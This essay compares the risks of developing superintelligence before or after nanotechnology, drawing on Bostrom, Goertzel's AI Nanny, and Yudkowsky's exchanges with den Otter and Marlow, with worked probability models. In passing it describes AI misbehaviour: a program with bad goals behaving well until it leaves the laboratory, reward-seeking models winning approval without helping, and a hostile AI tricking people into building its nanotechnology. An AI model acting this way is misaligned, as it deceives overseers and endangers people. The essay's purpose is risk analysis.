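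Some people doubted that the policing required a superintelligence. In August 2002, a contributor to the Extropians thread *Nightline comments on AI* proposed letting people own machines that make particular things, such as meals or beams for skyscrapers, but not keep general-purpose assemblers at home. The writer thought individuals would still get more than 99% of the benefits, and that setting up and policing this would not take a superintelligence. This seems right for ordinary owners, who have no use for a machine that can build weapons. But the superintelligence was supposed to deal with people who want to use nanotechnology to coerce or kill others, and the writer made an exception for them, saying only that society must be prepared to defend itself against them.

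### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something like a temporary singleton. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to surveillance systems all over the world and in control of a huge force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel called it a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

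Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets smaller and less skilled groups do more damage, and that people will become less and less able to monitor it. Kurzweil had suggested giving up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that government agencies were quick or clever enough to enforce this without an AI's help. He also thought nobody had any idea how to build the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky wanted, whereas an AI Nanny seemed to him a very large engineering project that might take a couple of decades.

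Like Bostrom's proposal, this one would use AI to hold nanotechnology back, but the Nanny would hold superintelligence back too. The abstract of Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, even allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. If a limited AI could protect people from nanoweapons for two centuries, they would not need to risk building a full superintelligence for that protection, and could spend the time learning how to build one safely.

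The AI probably would not be limited enough for this. Goertzel suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which would probably meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered a stronger version of this complaint by arguing that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, which the Nanny would not do. This is a fair point, but the programmers would still have to specify the goals correctly, a problem for which he admitted he had no perfect solution. He wanted the Nanny to be open-minded about whether it had misunderstood its goals, but it might misunderstand that instruction too.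 He also considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw in the whole approach after the Nanny had taken control, but he offered no remedy and wrote only "Oops."

A less intelligent Nanny would be less dangerous but also worse at its job. Goertzel compares the Nanny to a bright person who supervises a room full of chimps and would easily notice if one was about to invent something. The comparison works only if nobody else has an AI of similar ability. Elsewhere he favoured developing AI in the open, which he expected to produce several advanced AIs in different places. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) guesses that this would be safer than a single project. But having more of these AIs would make the Nanny's job harder.

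In the same review, Goertzel complained that Bostrom's book says too little about the possibility that AI could protect people from other technologies. By 2015, then, he was defending something close to Bostrom's own earlier argument. He said that nobody should assume defences against biotechnology and nanotechnology will outpace the weapons, and he thought AI had a good chance of saving people from terrorists who used such weapons. He gave no figures and presented this as his own subjective estimate.

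Goertzel called the Nanny odious in 2011, and in 2015 he accepted that it would be "a kind of 'police state'", though he hoped that compassion and material abundance would make it unlike any police state in history. One critic had asked what would stop the builders from secretly programming the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that other people might then capture and torture them for the password, but that risk gives the builders more reason to hide the password than to leave it out. His better suggestion was to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process.

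Goertzel thought that either one party could install the Nanny without asking anybody, or the most powerful governments could install it by cooperating more closely than they do now. Acting alone is an attempt to seize the world, and it invites a pre-emptive attack. Governments that trusted one another enough to hand their robots and cameras to a single machine could probably also agree to the inspections that Gubrud wanted, which might prevent the arms race without any AI. The Nanny would still be better than human inspectors at finding a small group with a single replicator.

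## How nanotechnology first would change the danger from AI

Bostrom's third premise is that nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer. Yudkowsky came to believe the stronger claim that nanotechnology would make superintelligence more dangerous, because of the computers that assemblers could build.

### Computing power in place of understanding

Computers are an obvious early product for anyone who owns an assembler. In July 2000, Yudkowsky expected the first molecular materials to be too expensive for anything but computers, with prices falling about tenfold a year. Computers would still be affordable because they need so little material. One the size of a bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so even at a million dollars a gram it would cost about a millionth of a dollar. The Foresight Institute's *Bottom Up Technology* describes an imaginary tour of a historic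 factory whose memory chip was the first mass-market product of nanotechnology. Computers also look harmless, so a government that would never let people keep assemblers at home might see no reason to stop them from buying faster laptops.

Cheap computing matters because programmers can use it instead of insight. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion chess moves a second (the usual figure is 200 million positions) to Garry Kasparov's two. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with far less knowledge of the game because it could try so many more possibilities.

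Simulated evolution requires even less insight. A programmer makes random changes to many programs, tests them all, copies the ones that score best, and repeats. The programmer needs a test for success but doesn't need to know why the winners work. Natural selection produced the human brain this way, with no understanding, so the method can work if there is enough computation.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky argued that as hardware improves, people need less understanding to build AI. He suggested asking how much understanding AI's builders need, instead of the usual question of how much hardware AI requires.

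Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why better hardware would also help developers make the AI friendly. It is easy to test whether a program can solve a puzzle but much harder to test what its goals are, because a program with bad goals might behave well until it has left the laboratory. Brute force can therefore find a capable program and leave its goals to chance. Yudkowsky wrote that it is acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but disastrous to succeed at AI and fail to make it friendly. Faster computers make that disaster easier to bring about. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls one point every eighteen months.

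In the same chapter, he doubted that a thousand times as much hardware would produce anything close to a thousand times as much intelligence. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which suggested to him that software matters more. But his argument requires only that more hardware make AI easier to build, and he still expected it to take tremendous effort.

### From rescue plan to threat

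Yudkowsky had once wanted to build an AI by brute force himself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called this the most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology coming first, ahead of fallbacks such as survival stations in space. Programmers would design a seed AI in advance but not run it. As soon as nanocomputers went on sale, they would load the program and let it improve itself, so superintelligence would arrive almost as soon as the hardware. He expected to be able to buy the machines on the open market, or to get them from fellow transhumanists if Zyvex made them.

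In a message that March, Yudkowsky (2000) said he needed at least 10¹⁷ operations a second and 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, which his other figures imply was his estimate for a single human brain. He doubted that he could brute-force an AI with less than 10²¹ operations a second and 10¹⁶ bytes, which he described as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. With 10²⁴ operations a second and 10¹⁹ bytes, he could run an evolving population. He wanted nanocomputers to go to himself and three established AI researchers, Douglas Hofstadter, Douglas Lenat and Hans Moravec. If governments insisted on regulating them, he hoped somebody would have the influence to get four or five licences.

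Even the largest of these machines would not make it easy to evolve a mind. By Yudkowsky's figures, it could run about 100,000 human-sized minds at a hundred times human speed. If a mind needs twenty years of experience to grow up, a generation would take about ten weeks. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 300,000 generations ago, so repeating that much evolution would take about 60,000 years. A programmer can select much more harshly than nature does, and Yudkowsky hoped to evolve the modules of a mind instead of whole individuals, which might be far quicker. But he would then need to know something about what the modules are and how to test them, and brute force was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

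Yudkowsky did not explain in either place how an AI made this way would get good goals. Ten months later, in January 2001, he treated that as the central problem in a reply to John Marlow, who had written to him in favour of developing nanotechnology but against building an AI brighter than humans, which Marlow thought could end only in disaster. Yudkowsky replied that success with Friendly AI would make nanotechnology easier to handle, but success with nanotechnology would not help with AI. He said nanocomputers would have thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, and anyone who owned one could create an AI, because doing so would then take "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom".

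Yudkowsky didn't say why he had changed his mind. Most likely, he had become more selective about the kind of AI he wanted. If anyone with a fast computer can make a superintelligence, that is good news for someone who would accept almost any kind, but terrible news for someone who would accept only a friendly one. He told Marlow that he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, so he might still have liked a nanocomputer for himself, but he could not count on being the first to use one.

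He also told Marlow that the world's networked computers already had enough power to create an AI. If so, people did not need nanotechnology to build one. Nanocomputers would only let people with less understanding build one, which is a smaller change than his warning suggests.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book contains the best version of the argument, because it argues that nanotechnology could make things worse even if people handled it well and never fought a nanowar. Yudkowsky imagines a benign international consortium that prevents accidents, builds global defences against malicious replicators, and keeps the most basic tools to itself. Nanocomputers spread anyway, because people get round the restrictions or nobody imposed any. Then somebody uses them to brute-force an unfriendly AI, which ends humanity.

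By this time he no longer wanted the licences. He doubted that limits on using supercomputers in AI research would do much good, so he would not argue for them, but he would not put much effort into fighting them either. He didn't expect "the good guys" to need the fastest machines, because brute force would not make an AI friendly.

A hostile AI might also steal existing assemblers. The chapter suggests that this matters little if the AI is very intelligent. Yudkowsky sketched how such an AI might design proteins, order the DNA for them from commercial laboratories, trick somebody into mixing the vials, and have its own nanotechnology in about a week. Stealing assemblers would therefore save it only about a week. They would make much more difference to an AI that could misuse nanotechnology but wasn't intelligent enough to invent it.

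The consortium would have some advantages that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. If it has kept assemblers away from every terrorist on Earth, it must be very good at monitoring people, and it could use the same inspectors to control nanocomputers, which assemblers also make. Its members would also have practice in handling a technology that could kill everyone. This seems to me the best reason to think that nanotechnology first could make AI safer, but it depends on how people survived. A civilisation that survived by strictly controlling assemblers could probably control computers too, but one that survived by building a good shield might control very little, and a shield against replicators wouldn't stop somebody running a program.

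### Secrecy and haste

In July 2000, before he changed his mind about brute force, Yudkowsky worried that governments would treat nanocomputers as military equipment and that AI researchers, particularly the Singularity Institute, would be unable to get them. He thought the situation would be even worse if nanotechnology arrived within five years and nobody had the code for a brute-force AI ready, although people might still manage some crude biological enhancement of intelligence.

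By his 2001 reasoning, secrecy has one clear benefit, since it keeps nanocomputers away from careless people as well as careful ones. Ten military laboratories are less likely than ten million private owners to include a reckless one. But those laboratories would belong to governments in the arms race that Gubrud described, in which falling an hour behind could be decisive. A government that expected a rival to disarm it might run a superintelligence that its own programmers did not trust. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking the programmers' work.

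Governments and companies are already racing to build AI without nanotechnology, so nanotechnology would add to the danger only to the extent that it made them hurry more. That effect could be large if the losers expect to be conquered within days, and much smaller if assemblers improve as gradually as Yudkowsky predicted in that same message.

### Uploading

Bostrom's main exception to his third premise was uploading, or copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier. This route to superintelligence is attractive because an upload starts with human values, so nobody has to work out how to write them down. Bostrom did not himself say that this route was safer.

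In a draft of his chapter for the 2008 book, Yudkowsky (2006) accepted that a nice human already has all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. He objected that an AI would almost certainly arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. The most likely way to scan a brain neuron by neuron is with advanced nanotechnology, which would also provide enormous computing power. Running the scan would take far more computation than the brain uses, because the program would have to simulate messy biology in detail. By the time anyone could do this, researchers would also have spent years studying detailed images of working brain circuits. They would therefore have more than enough hardware, and probably more than enough knowledge, to build an AI without copying a brain.

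The upload would not be superintelligent at first, and Yudkowsky thought that improving it would be harder still. The brain did not evolve to be modified by people, and small changes in its chemistry can cause serious mental illness. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aeroplane.

But an upload could be useful without any improvement to its mind. A hundred copies of careful AI researchers, running at a hundred times human speed, would do 10,000 years of work in a year, and they could spend it learning how to make an AI friendly. Yudkowsky's objections to altering brains don't apply to this plan, though his point about timing does. While the uploads worked on safety, other people with nanocomputers could be brute-forcing an AI. The plan works only if the uploads' owners are well ahead of everyone else, or if somebody strictly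 controls the computers.

Uploads have dangers of their own. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom notes that they could copy themselves almost instantly. Unless somebody prevented it, uploads that spent all their time on profitable work might crowd out those that spent some of it on things people value. A person who made a million fast copies of themselves before anyone else had any might also become impossible to resist, whatever their values were. Uploading is a real exception, but mainly in a world that already has nanocomputers under firm control.

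The exception also matters less if people can upload minds without nanotechnology. Yudkowsky mentions nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle's suggestion that ordinary improvements in imaging, such as better electron microscopy, might be enough to scan a whole brain.

### What ordinary chips have shown

Nobody has built a nanocomputer, but ordinary chips have made part of the argument testable. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and has 80 billion bytes of memory. The table gives the number of H100s equivalent to each machine that Yudkowsky asked for in March 2000.

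| What he wanted it for | Operations a second | Chips needed for the speed | Chips needed for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 1,250 |
| Brute-forcing an AI | 10²¹ | 1 million | 125,000 |
| An evolving population | 10²⁴ | 1 billion | 125 million |

About 1,250 chips therefore meet his minimum. Companies have been running 100,000 or more in one place since 2024. The largest data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of newer, faster chips, which brings them close to the machine he wanted for brute-forcing an AI.

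Companies' work with these machines supports Yudkowsky's main idea. To make a large language model, engineers choose a general structure for the network, and a training program then repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well and scores well on tasks. The resulting models can write software and prove new theorems, although engineers did not design these abilities one by one and nobody can fully explain how the models do it. Their makers have used computing power in place of a theory of intelligence, as Yudkowsky said people would. Their method is much more efficient than simulated evolution, because the training program calculates which way to change each number instead of trying changes at random.

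His claim that anyone could do it has held up less well. A computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain, by his estimate of the brain, is equivalent to about 100,000 of these chips. Companies with that much hardware have still needed skilled engineers, vast collections of human writing, and methods that took researchers decades to develop. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Yudkowsky's minimum machine could have done that in about five weeks, but nobody in 2000 would have known how to make GPT-3 with it. So a thousand brains' worth of computing does not make knowledge unnecessary, though a million might.

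Computing power has also helped more than he expected with one part of friendliness, which is getting a machine to understand what people want. In his 2008 chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he called it a major technical challenge to make software that does what its programmers mean and not just what they wrote. Large language models are much better than small ones at working out what somebody means by a vague request, and developers can train them to act on it.

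Getting it to care is harder. Developers reward a model for answers that people or automatic graders approve of, and the model may learn to win approval without being helpful. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, a superintelligence built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction rewrites their brains to make them satisfied. Today's models are weak enough for developers to catch and correct many of their faults, so success with them is limited evidence about a superintelligence. That success does show that Yudkowsky was wrong to say that extra computing power does not help at all with friendliness, though extra computing power probably still helps more with making AI powerful.

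Ordinary chips have thus already produced some of the danger that Yudkowsky expected from nanocomputers. If assemblers arrived now, they would mainly change who could build advanced AI. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city, so few organisations can afford one, and governments can see where they are. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined, which by his estimate of the brain means more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations a second. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, and this desktop could do that many in under a second.

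In 2000, the owner of such a machine would not have known what to do with it. Since then, effective training methods have been published, and thousands of people know how to use them. An owner today would run short of good training data long before running short of computing power, so might not get a superintelligence immediately. But they could make a great many attempts, and they would be hard to find because the machine would not need its own power station.

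## Comparing the two orders with probabilities

Bostrom counted one gamble if superintelligence comes first and two if nanotechnology does. To allow for the possibility that the gamble on superintelligence is worse in one order than in the other, one can give each danger its own probability:

- *s* is the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if it comes first.
- *s′* is the chance that it does so if it comes second, in a world that has survived nanotechnology until then.
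- *n* is the chance that nanotechnology causes one if it comes first, in the years before superintelligence arrives.
- *n′* is the chance that it does so in a world with a friendly superintelligence.

Humanity has to survive both technologies, so one multiplies its chance of surviving the first by its chance of then surviving the second. Superintelligence first is safer when

(1 − *s*)(1 − *n′*) > (1 − *n*)(1 − *s′*)

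### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 30%, *n* is 20% and *n′* is zero. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first and *s′* is also 30%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The two orders tie when 0.8 × (1 − *s′*) equals 0.7, so when *s′* is 12.5%. With these numbers, nanotechnology first is safer only if coming second cuts the risk from superintelligence by more than half.

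A much smaller cut may be enough with other numbers. The table gives the value of *s′* at which the two orders tie, again with *n′* at zero.

| Risk from superintelligence if it comes first (*s*) | *n* = 5% | *n* = 20% | *n* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | No tie | No tie |
| 30% | 26% | 12.5% | No tie |
| 50% | 47% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 89% | 87.5% | 80% |

"No tie" means that developing superintelligence first is safer even if a later superintelligence would be perfectly safe. This happens whenever *n* is greater than *s*, because nanotechnology is then more likely to destroy the world than superintelligence would be if it came first.

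Bostrom's 2002 ranking of the causes of sudden extinction put the misuse of nanotechnology above a badly programmed superintelligence, which suggests that he thought *n* was greater than *s*. If so, he could reach his conclusion without assuming that nanotechnology would fail to make superintelligence safer. But *s* also includes disasters that leave some kind of advanced civilisation in place, and Bostrom lists flawed superintelligence among those too.

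By the time of his 2014 book, Bostrom seems to have changed his mind about which danger was greater. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, reports that he thought the risk of waiting without superintelligence was low compared with the risk of creating it. He calls the first a state risk, because it grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, and the second a step risk, because people incur it once. If the step risk is larger, the premise about making superintelligence safer matters again.

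The same post gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that some very improbable step must explain why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations before they spread through space. An unfriendly superintelligence is unlikely to be the cause, since it would probably spread through space itself. In July 1999 Yudkowsky used a similar argument against den Otter, asking why superintelligences had not already consumed the Earth. Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first intelligent species, and Bostrom's 2002 paper lists several steps in the evolution of life that might have been the improbable one. The lack of signs of other civilisations is therefore only weak evidence that *n* is greater than *s*.

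The bottom row of the table shows that if superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone, a small improvement in AI safety is enough to justify developing nanotechnology first. When *n* is 20%, nanotechnology first breaks even if *s′* falls from 90% to 87.5%. The chance of surviving superintelligence then rises by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%, which offsets the 20% risk from nanotechnology. People who are very pessimistic about AI should therefore be the most willing to accept other dangers in exchange for a small improvement in its safety.

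Yudkowsky later became such a person, but he was not one when he argued for developing AI first. He later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he acknowledged Friendly AI as a consideration, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure", and he compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt.

The example also assumes that a friendly superintelligence removes all the danger from nanotechnology (*n′* = 0). That is plausible for a singleton that can stop anyone from building weapons, but too optimistic for an AI that only gives advice. If *n′* is 5%, the chance of survival with superintelligence first falls from 70% to 66.5%, and the orders tie when *s′* is about 17%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress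 might bring, separately from the danger of AI takeover.

### Yudkowsky's formula

On 11 January 2001, Yudkowsky sketched two futures in an exchange with John Marlow, who wanted nanotechnology but not superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces two risks, because "a successful active shield can't build a Friendly AI". If greater-than-human intelligence comes first, humanity faces one, because a successful Friendly AI can help deal with nanotechnology. Bostrom published the same count of risks two years later.

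On the 13th, Yudkowsky gave a formula for humanity's chance of survival that multiplies the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology, the chance that Friendly AI is possible, and the chance that whoever builds the first AI makes it friendly.

To compare this with the inequality, let *a* be the chance that AI comes first. Humanity's total chance of survival is then

*a*(1 − *s*)(1 − *n′*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*)(1 − *s′*)

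The part before the plus sign covers the futures in which AI comes first, and the part after it covers the rest. Yudkowsky's formula omits the second part. He told Marlow that he did not see any way of developing nanotechnology "that doesn't end in a short war", so for him *n* was 1 and the second part, which is multiplied by 1 − *n*, was zero. He also took *n′* to be zero, which leaves *a*(1 − *s*). He split 1 − *s* into the chance that Friendly AI is possible and the chance that its first builders succeed.

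Setting *n* to 1 makes it far more important that AI comes first. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of coming first and *s* is 30%. By Yudkowsky's formula, humanity then has a 35% chance of survival, and raising the chance that AI comes first to 60% adds seven percentage points. If *n* is instead 20% and *s′* is 30%, the chance of survival is 63%, and the same change adds only 1.4 points.

Yudkowsky set *n* to 1 because he had argued in 1999 that nanotechnology would favour attack over defence and undo deterrence. That argument supports a high *n*, but it does not show that survival is impossible. In his message two days earlier, he had assumed that people might survive, since there is no second risk to face if the first is certain to kill everyone.

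Just before the formula, he gives a better argument, which is that Friendly AI helps with nanotechnology but not the reverse. He wrote that because of this asymmetry, it does not matter which of them is the greater risk. The algebra supports this, because if *s′* equals *s*, the factor 1 − *s* cancels from both sides of the inequality, leaving only the condition that *n′* is less than *n*. In the worked example, even if superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first, compared with 8% if nanotechnology does.

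Bostrom states the same asymmetry more cautiously, saying only that developing nanotechnology first would do "little" to reduce the risks of superintelligence, with uploading as a possible exception. Yudkowsky allows no exception, and his warning about brute-force AI implies that *s′* is greater than *s*. His formula does not use this claim, because AI poses no further risk to a world that nanotechnology has already destroyed.

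### Which is the worse weapon

Den Otter had been making a different objection since 1999. That July, he told Yudkowsky that people could run from nanotechnology, hide from it and even fight it successfully, but could do none of these things with a superhuman AI. He concluded that nanotechnology leaves "some room for error" and AI leaves much less, or none.

Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence was the ultimate weapon and added that it was inescapable. But he thought den Otter paid too much attention to how good or bad each outcome would be and too little to how likely it was. Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload themselves at the same moment and become superintelligent together. Yudkowsky thought this plan had so many preconditions that the world would probably destroy itself before they were met.

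Yudkowsky argued that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. He gave AIs a 10% chance of being benevolent, which he called extremely pessimistic, and den Otter a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload, which he called extremely optimistic. Den Otter asked Yudkowsky whether he would get into a machine that killed him 90% of the time, and Yudkowsky answered that nobody had offered him better odds.

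But the 10% is everybody's chance of a good outcome, while the 1% is one man's chance of getting a place in a very small group. Den Otter had said that the group could be 600 or 6,000 people for all he cared. He thought his plan gave everyone a better than 10% chance of survival, and the participants up to 50%. He had no more evidence for his figures than Yudkowsky had for his, but a fair comparison would have set the 10% against the chance that uploading saves humanity.

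On 1 August, den Otter argued to Yudkowsky that a nuclear or nanotechnology war would probably leave survivors, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody. He said the real question was how likely such a war was in the next thirty years, and he took comfort from the half-century without a nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied the same day that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, and "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience". He put the chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent at 50%, though he said it felt like 10% on some days and 70% on others. He thought AI was humanity's best chance even on the days when it felt like 10%.

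Den Otter made the stronger argument about how destructive each technology would be. He wrote to Yudkowsky four days later that a replicator is stupid, so people can trick it, whereas a superintelligence can keep inventing new ways past their defences. Yudkowsky answered that he was afraid of weapons people would design on purpose. That is a fair point, but people who design weapons are still less clever than a superintelligence, and they usually want their own side to survive.

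Den Otter's objection is a powerful reason not to build superintelligence, but it is no reason to prefer building it second. Suppose he is right that nanotechnology has only a 5% chance of ending humanity and superintelligence has a 90% chance. If both arrive and *s′* equals *s*, humanity has a 10% chance of survival if superintelligence comes first and a 9.5% chance if nanotechnology does. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and the 5% covers all the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 95%.

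Marlow favoured nanotechnology even though he told Yudkowsky that it was by far the biggest risk he could see and that AI might be a close second. His reason was that nanotechnology offered nearly limitless benefits, while AI offered "only certain disaster". If disaster from AI were certain, *s* and *s′* would both be 1, and humanity would die in either order. Marlow could therefore consistently want nanotechnology first only if he thought people could avoid building superintelligence at all.

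Marlow also objected to creating something smarter than people "and then handing it all the weapons". Yudkowsky thought this was better than handing them to a human, since everyone knows what humans do with weapons. He said that an AI's power would not affect its trustworthiness, because only humans had evolved to win struggles for power. Marlow answered that he had never said it would, only that a more powerful AI would do more damage if it went wrong. That seems right, and a trustworthy character does not make a programming mistake any less harmful.

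Marlow listed three things that could go wrong. The military might tamper with the AI, the AI might malfunction and be impossible to shut off, or it might be so alien that nobody could predict what it would do next. Yudkowsky had accepted part of the last point the day before, when he wrote that even a Friendly AI would feel no obligation to humans for having written its code unless somebody put that feeling there. He thought programmers could deliberately build in the right motives. The outcome then depends on how well they do it, which is the third factor in his formula.

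Marlow then asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that the military would seize the AI at the critical moment. The formula has no separate factor for this. If there is a 20% chance that somebody seizes the AI and causes a catastrophe with it, the chance of survival in the worked example falls from 70% to 56% when superintelligence comes first. If the same risk applies to an AI developed after nanotechnology, the chance of survival in that order falls from 56% to 45%. The risk of seizure is therefore a reason to develop nanotechnology first only if seizure would be less likely after nanotechnology arrives, and it would probably be more likely after an arms race with assemblers.

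### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both answer objections like den Otter's by saying that humanity will have to face superintelligence sooner or later. Yudkowsky told Marlow that stopping progress would not be enough, since the world's networked computers could already run an AI. He said people would have to reverse progress worldwide and permanently, or a later generation would face the same problem.

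This argument was probably wrong about the computers of 2001, because nobody then knew how to write the program. It is stronger for the long run, since a permanent ban fails if anyone breaks it in any year. But people can avoid building something for much longer if they have not yet learned how.

Suppose the chance that anybody ever builds a superintelligence after nanotechnology arrives is only *q*. The probability of survival is then (1 − *n*)(1 − *qs′*), and with the numbers in the worked example, the two orders are equally safe when *q* is about 42%. Developing nanotechnology first would be safer if the chance of never building a superintelligence were above 58%.

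However, *n* would not stay at 20% in such a world. In the example, *n* covers only the years until superintelligence arrives. If it never arrives, the danger from nanotechnology continues until people end it some other way. Even if the risk were only 2% a year, humanity would probably not survive a century. So giving up superintelligence permanently makes sense only if people can make nanotechnology safe without it, or can give up nanotechnology too.

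Most people who objected to Yudkowsky's plan did not want to give it up permanently. In September 1999, den Otter told Yudkowsky that the best way to stop AI and nanotechnology from spreading was to hold them back for as long as possible. He suggested persuading individual scientists to stay away from dangerous research, noting that many who built the atomic bomb had regretted it. But he also said he was not very interested in stopping any technology, even AI. In March he had told Yudkowsky that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost "until he can transcend himself".

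People who now want to stop superintelligence development often say something similar, with less emphasis on themselves. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could properly steer it. Someone with this view can accept that superintelligence will come eventually but want it to come much later, when they expect it to be safer.

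### Whether coming second would make it safer

The result of the worked example therefore depends on whether *s′* could be as low as 12.5%. Nanotechnology could raise or lower *s′*. Nanocomputers would make it easier to build an AI that nobody understands, while uploading or practice at policing a dangerous technology might make AI safer. Researchers would also have more time to learn how to make an AI friendly, which could lower the risk.

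The need for more research time is a reason to build superintelligence later, but not a reason to build nanotechnology first. Suppose that twenty more years of research would cut the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 12.5%. If nanotechnology arrives during those years and *n* is 20%, humanity's chance of survival is still only 70%. If people can also delay nanotechnology for more than twenty years, superintelligence can still come first, and the chance is 87.5%. Only the improvements that nanotechnology itself causes count in favour of building it first.

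The probabilities can be multiplied even if the two risks are not independent, as long as *s′* is the AI risk in worlds that have survived nanotechnology. But setting *s′* equal to *s* assumes that these worlds handle AI no better than the average world. They would probably handle it better, since careless worlds are less likely to survive nanotechnology.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and nobody knows which. A careful world has no risk from nanotechnology and a 10% risk from superintelligence, while a careless one has a 40% risk from nanotechnology and a 50% risk from superintelligence. The average risks are the same as before, 20% and 30%. With superintelligence first, the overall chance of survival is still 70%. With nanotechnology first, it is 60% instead of 56%, and the risk from superintelligence among the worlds that survive nanotechnology is 25%.

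People in a surviving world would be right to feel more confident about AI, because nanotechnology would have destroyed many of the careless worlds. But it would not have made any world better at handling AI. A careful world has a 90% chance of surviving in either order, while a careless one has a 50% chance with superintelligence first and a 30% chance with nanotechnology first. So a low *s′* favours nanotechnology first only if surviving nanotechnology makes a world more careful than it would otherwise have been.

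A smaller disaster could also change which technology comes next. Yudkowsky told den Otter in August 1999 that he worried about nuclear war mainly for this reason. A global computer network would be much harder to rebuild than one laboratory working on assemblers, so he expected a nuclear war to make nanotechnology more likely to arrive first. He counted such a war as a defeat even if most people survived.

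### How long the gap would be

The value of *n* depends heavily on how long people have to live with nanotechnology before superintelligence arrives. If the risk of annihilation is 2% a year, *n* takes about eleven years to reach the 20% in the worked example. In July 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to become possible in 2015 and AI beyond the human level in 2020. Over those five years, a 2% yearly risk makes *n* about 10%, and the two orders tie when *s′* is about 23%. For *n* to reach 99% in five years, the yearly risk would have to be about 60%.

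Yudkowsky also believed that nanocomputers would make it easy to brute-force an AI. If so, the gap might be even shorter than five years, leaving less time for a nanowar. He could still have expected nearly everyone to die, but a very high *s′* would have justified that better than an *n* of 1.

If superintelligence came first, the gap before nanotechnology would probably be short. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly, so people would face whatever danger the technology still posed under its protection almost at once. If nobody would otherwise have built an assembler for a century, superintelligence would bring that danger forward by decades. This makes little difference if *n′* is close to zero, but it matters if the AI is friendly but too weak to stop people from misusing the technology.

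If assemblers are a century away without AI, *n* is also zero for most of that century, and people could spend decades making superintelligence safer without any risk from nanotechnology. They would still face other dangers while they waited. In his 2014 book, as quoted in a chapter summary on the Productivity Readers blog, Bostrom says that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes and would eliminate or reduce many man-made ones. He thought the natural risks were comparatively small over the relevant period, so most of the danger in waiting would come from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other man-made threats.

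## Whether the order can be chosen

Comparing the two orders is useful only if people can influence which technology comes first. Bostrom thought they could. Other writers doubted it. Some thought nobody can control technology that precisely, and others thought nanotechnology depends too heavily on AI to ever come first.

### Differential technological development

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom writes that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that some people evade can still be worth having if each violation does limited damage, as when a few factories secretly make chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But a single group that secretly makes nanobots able to copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

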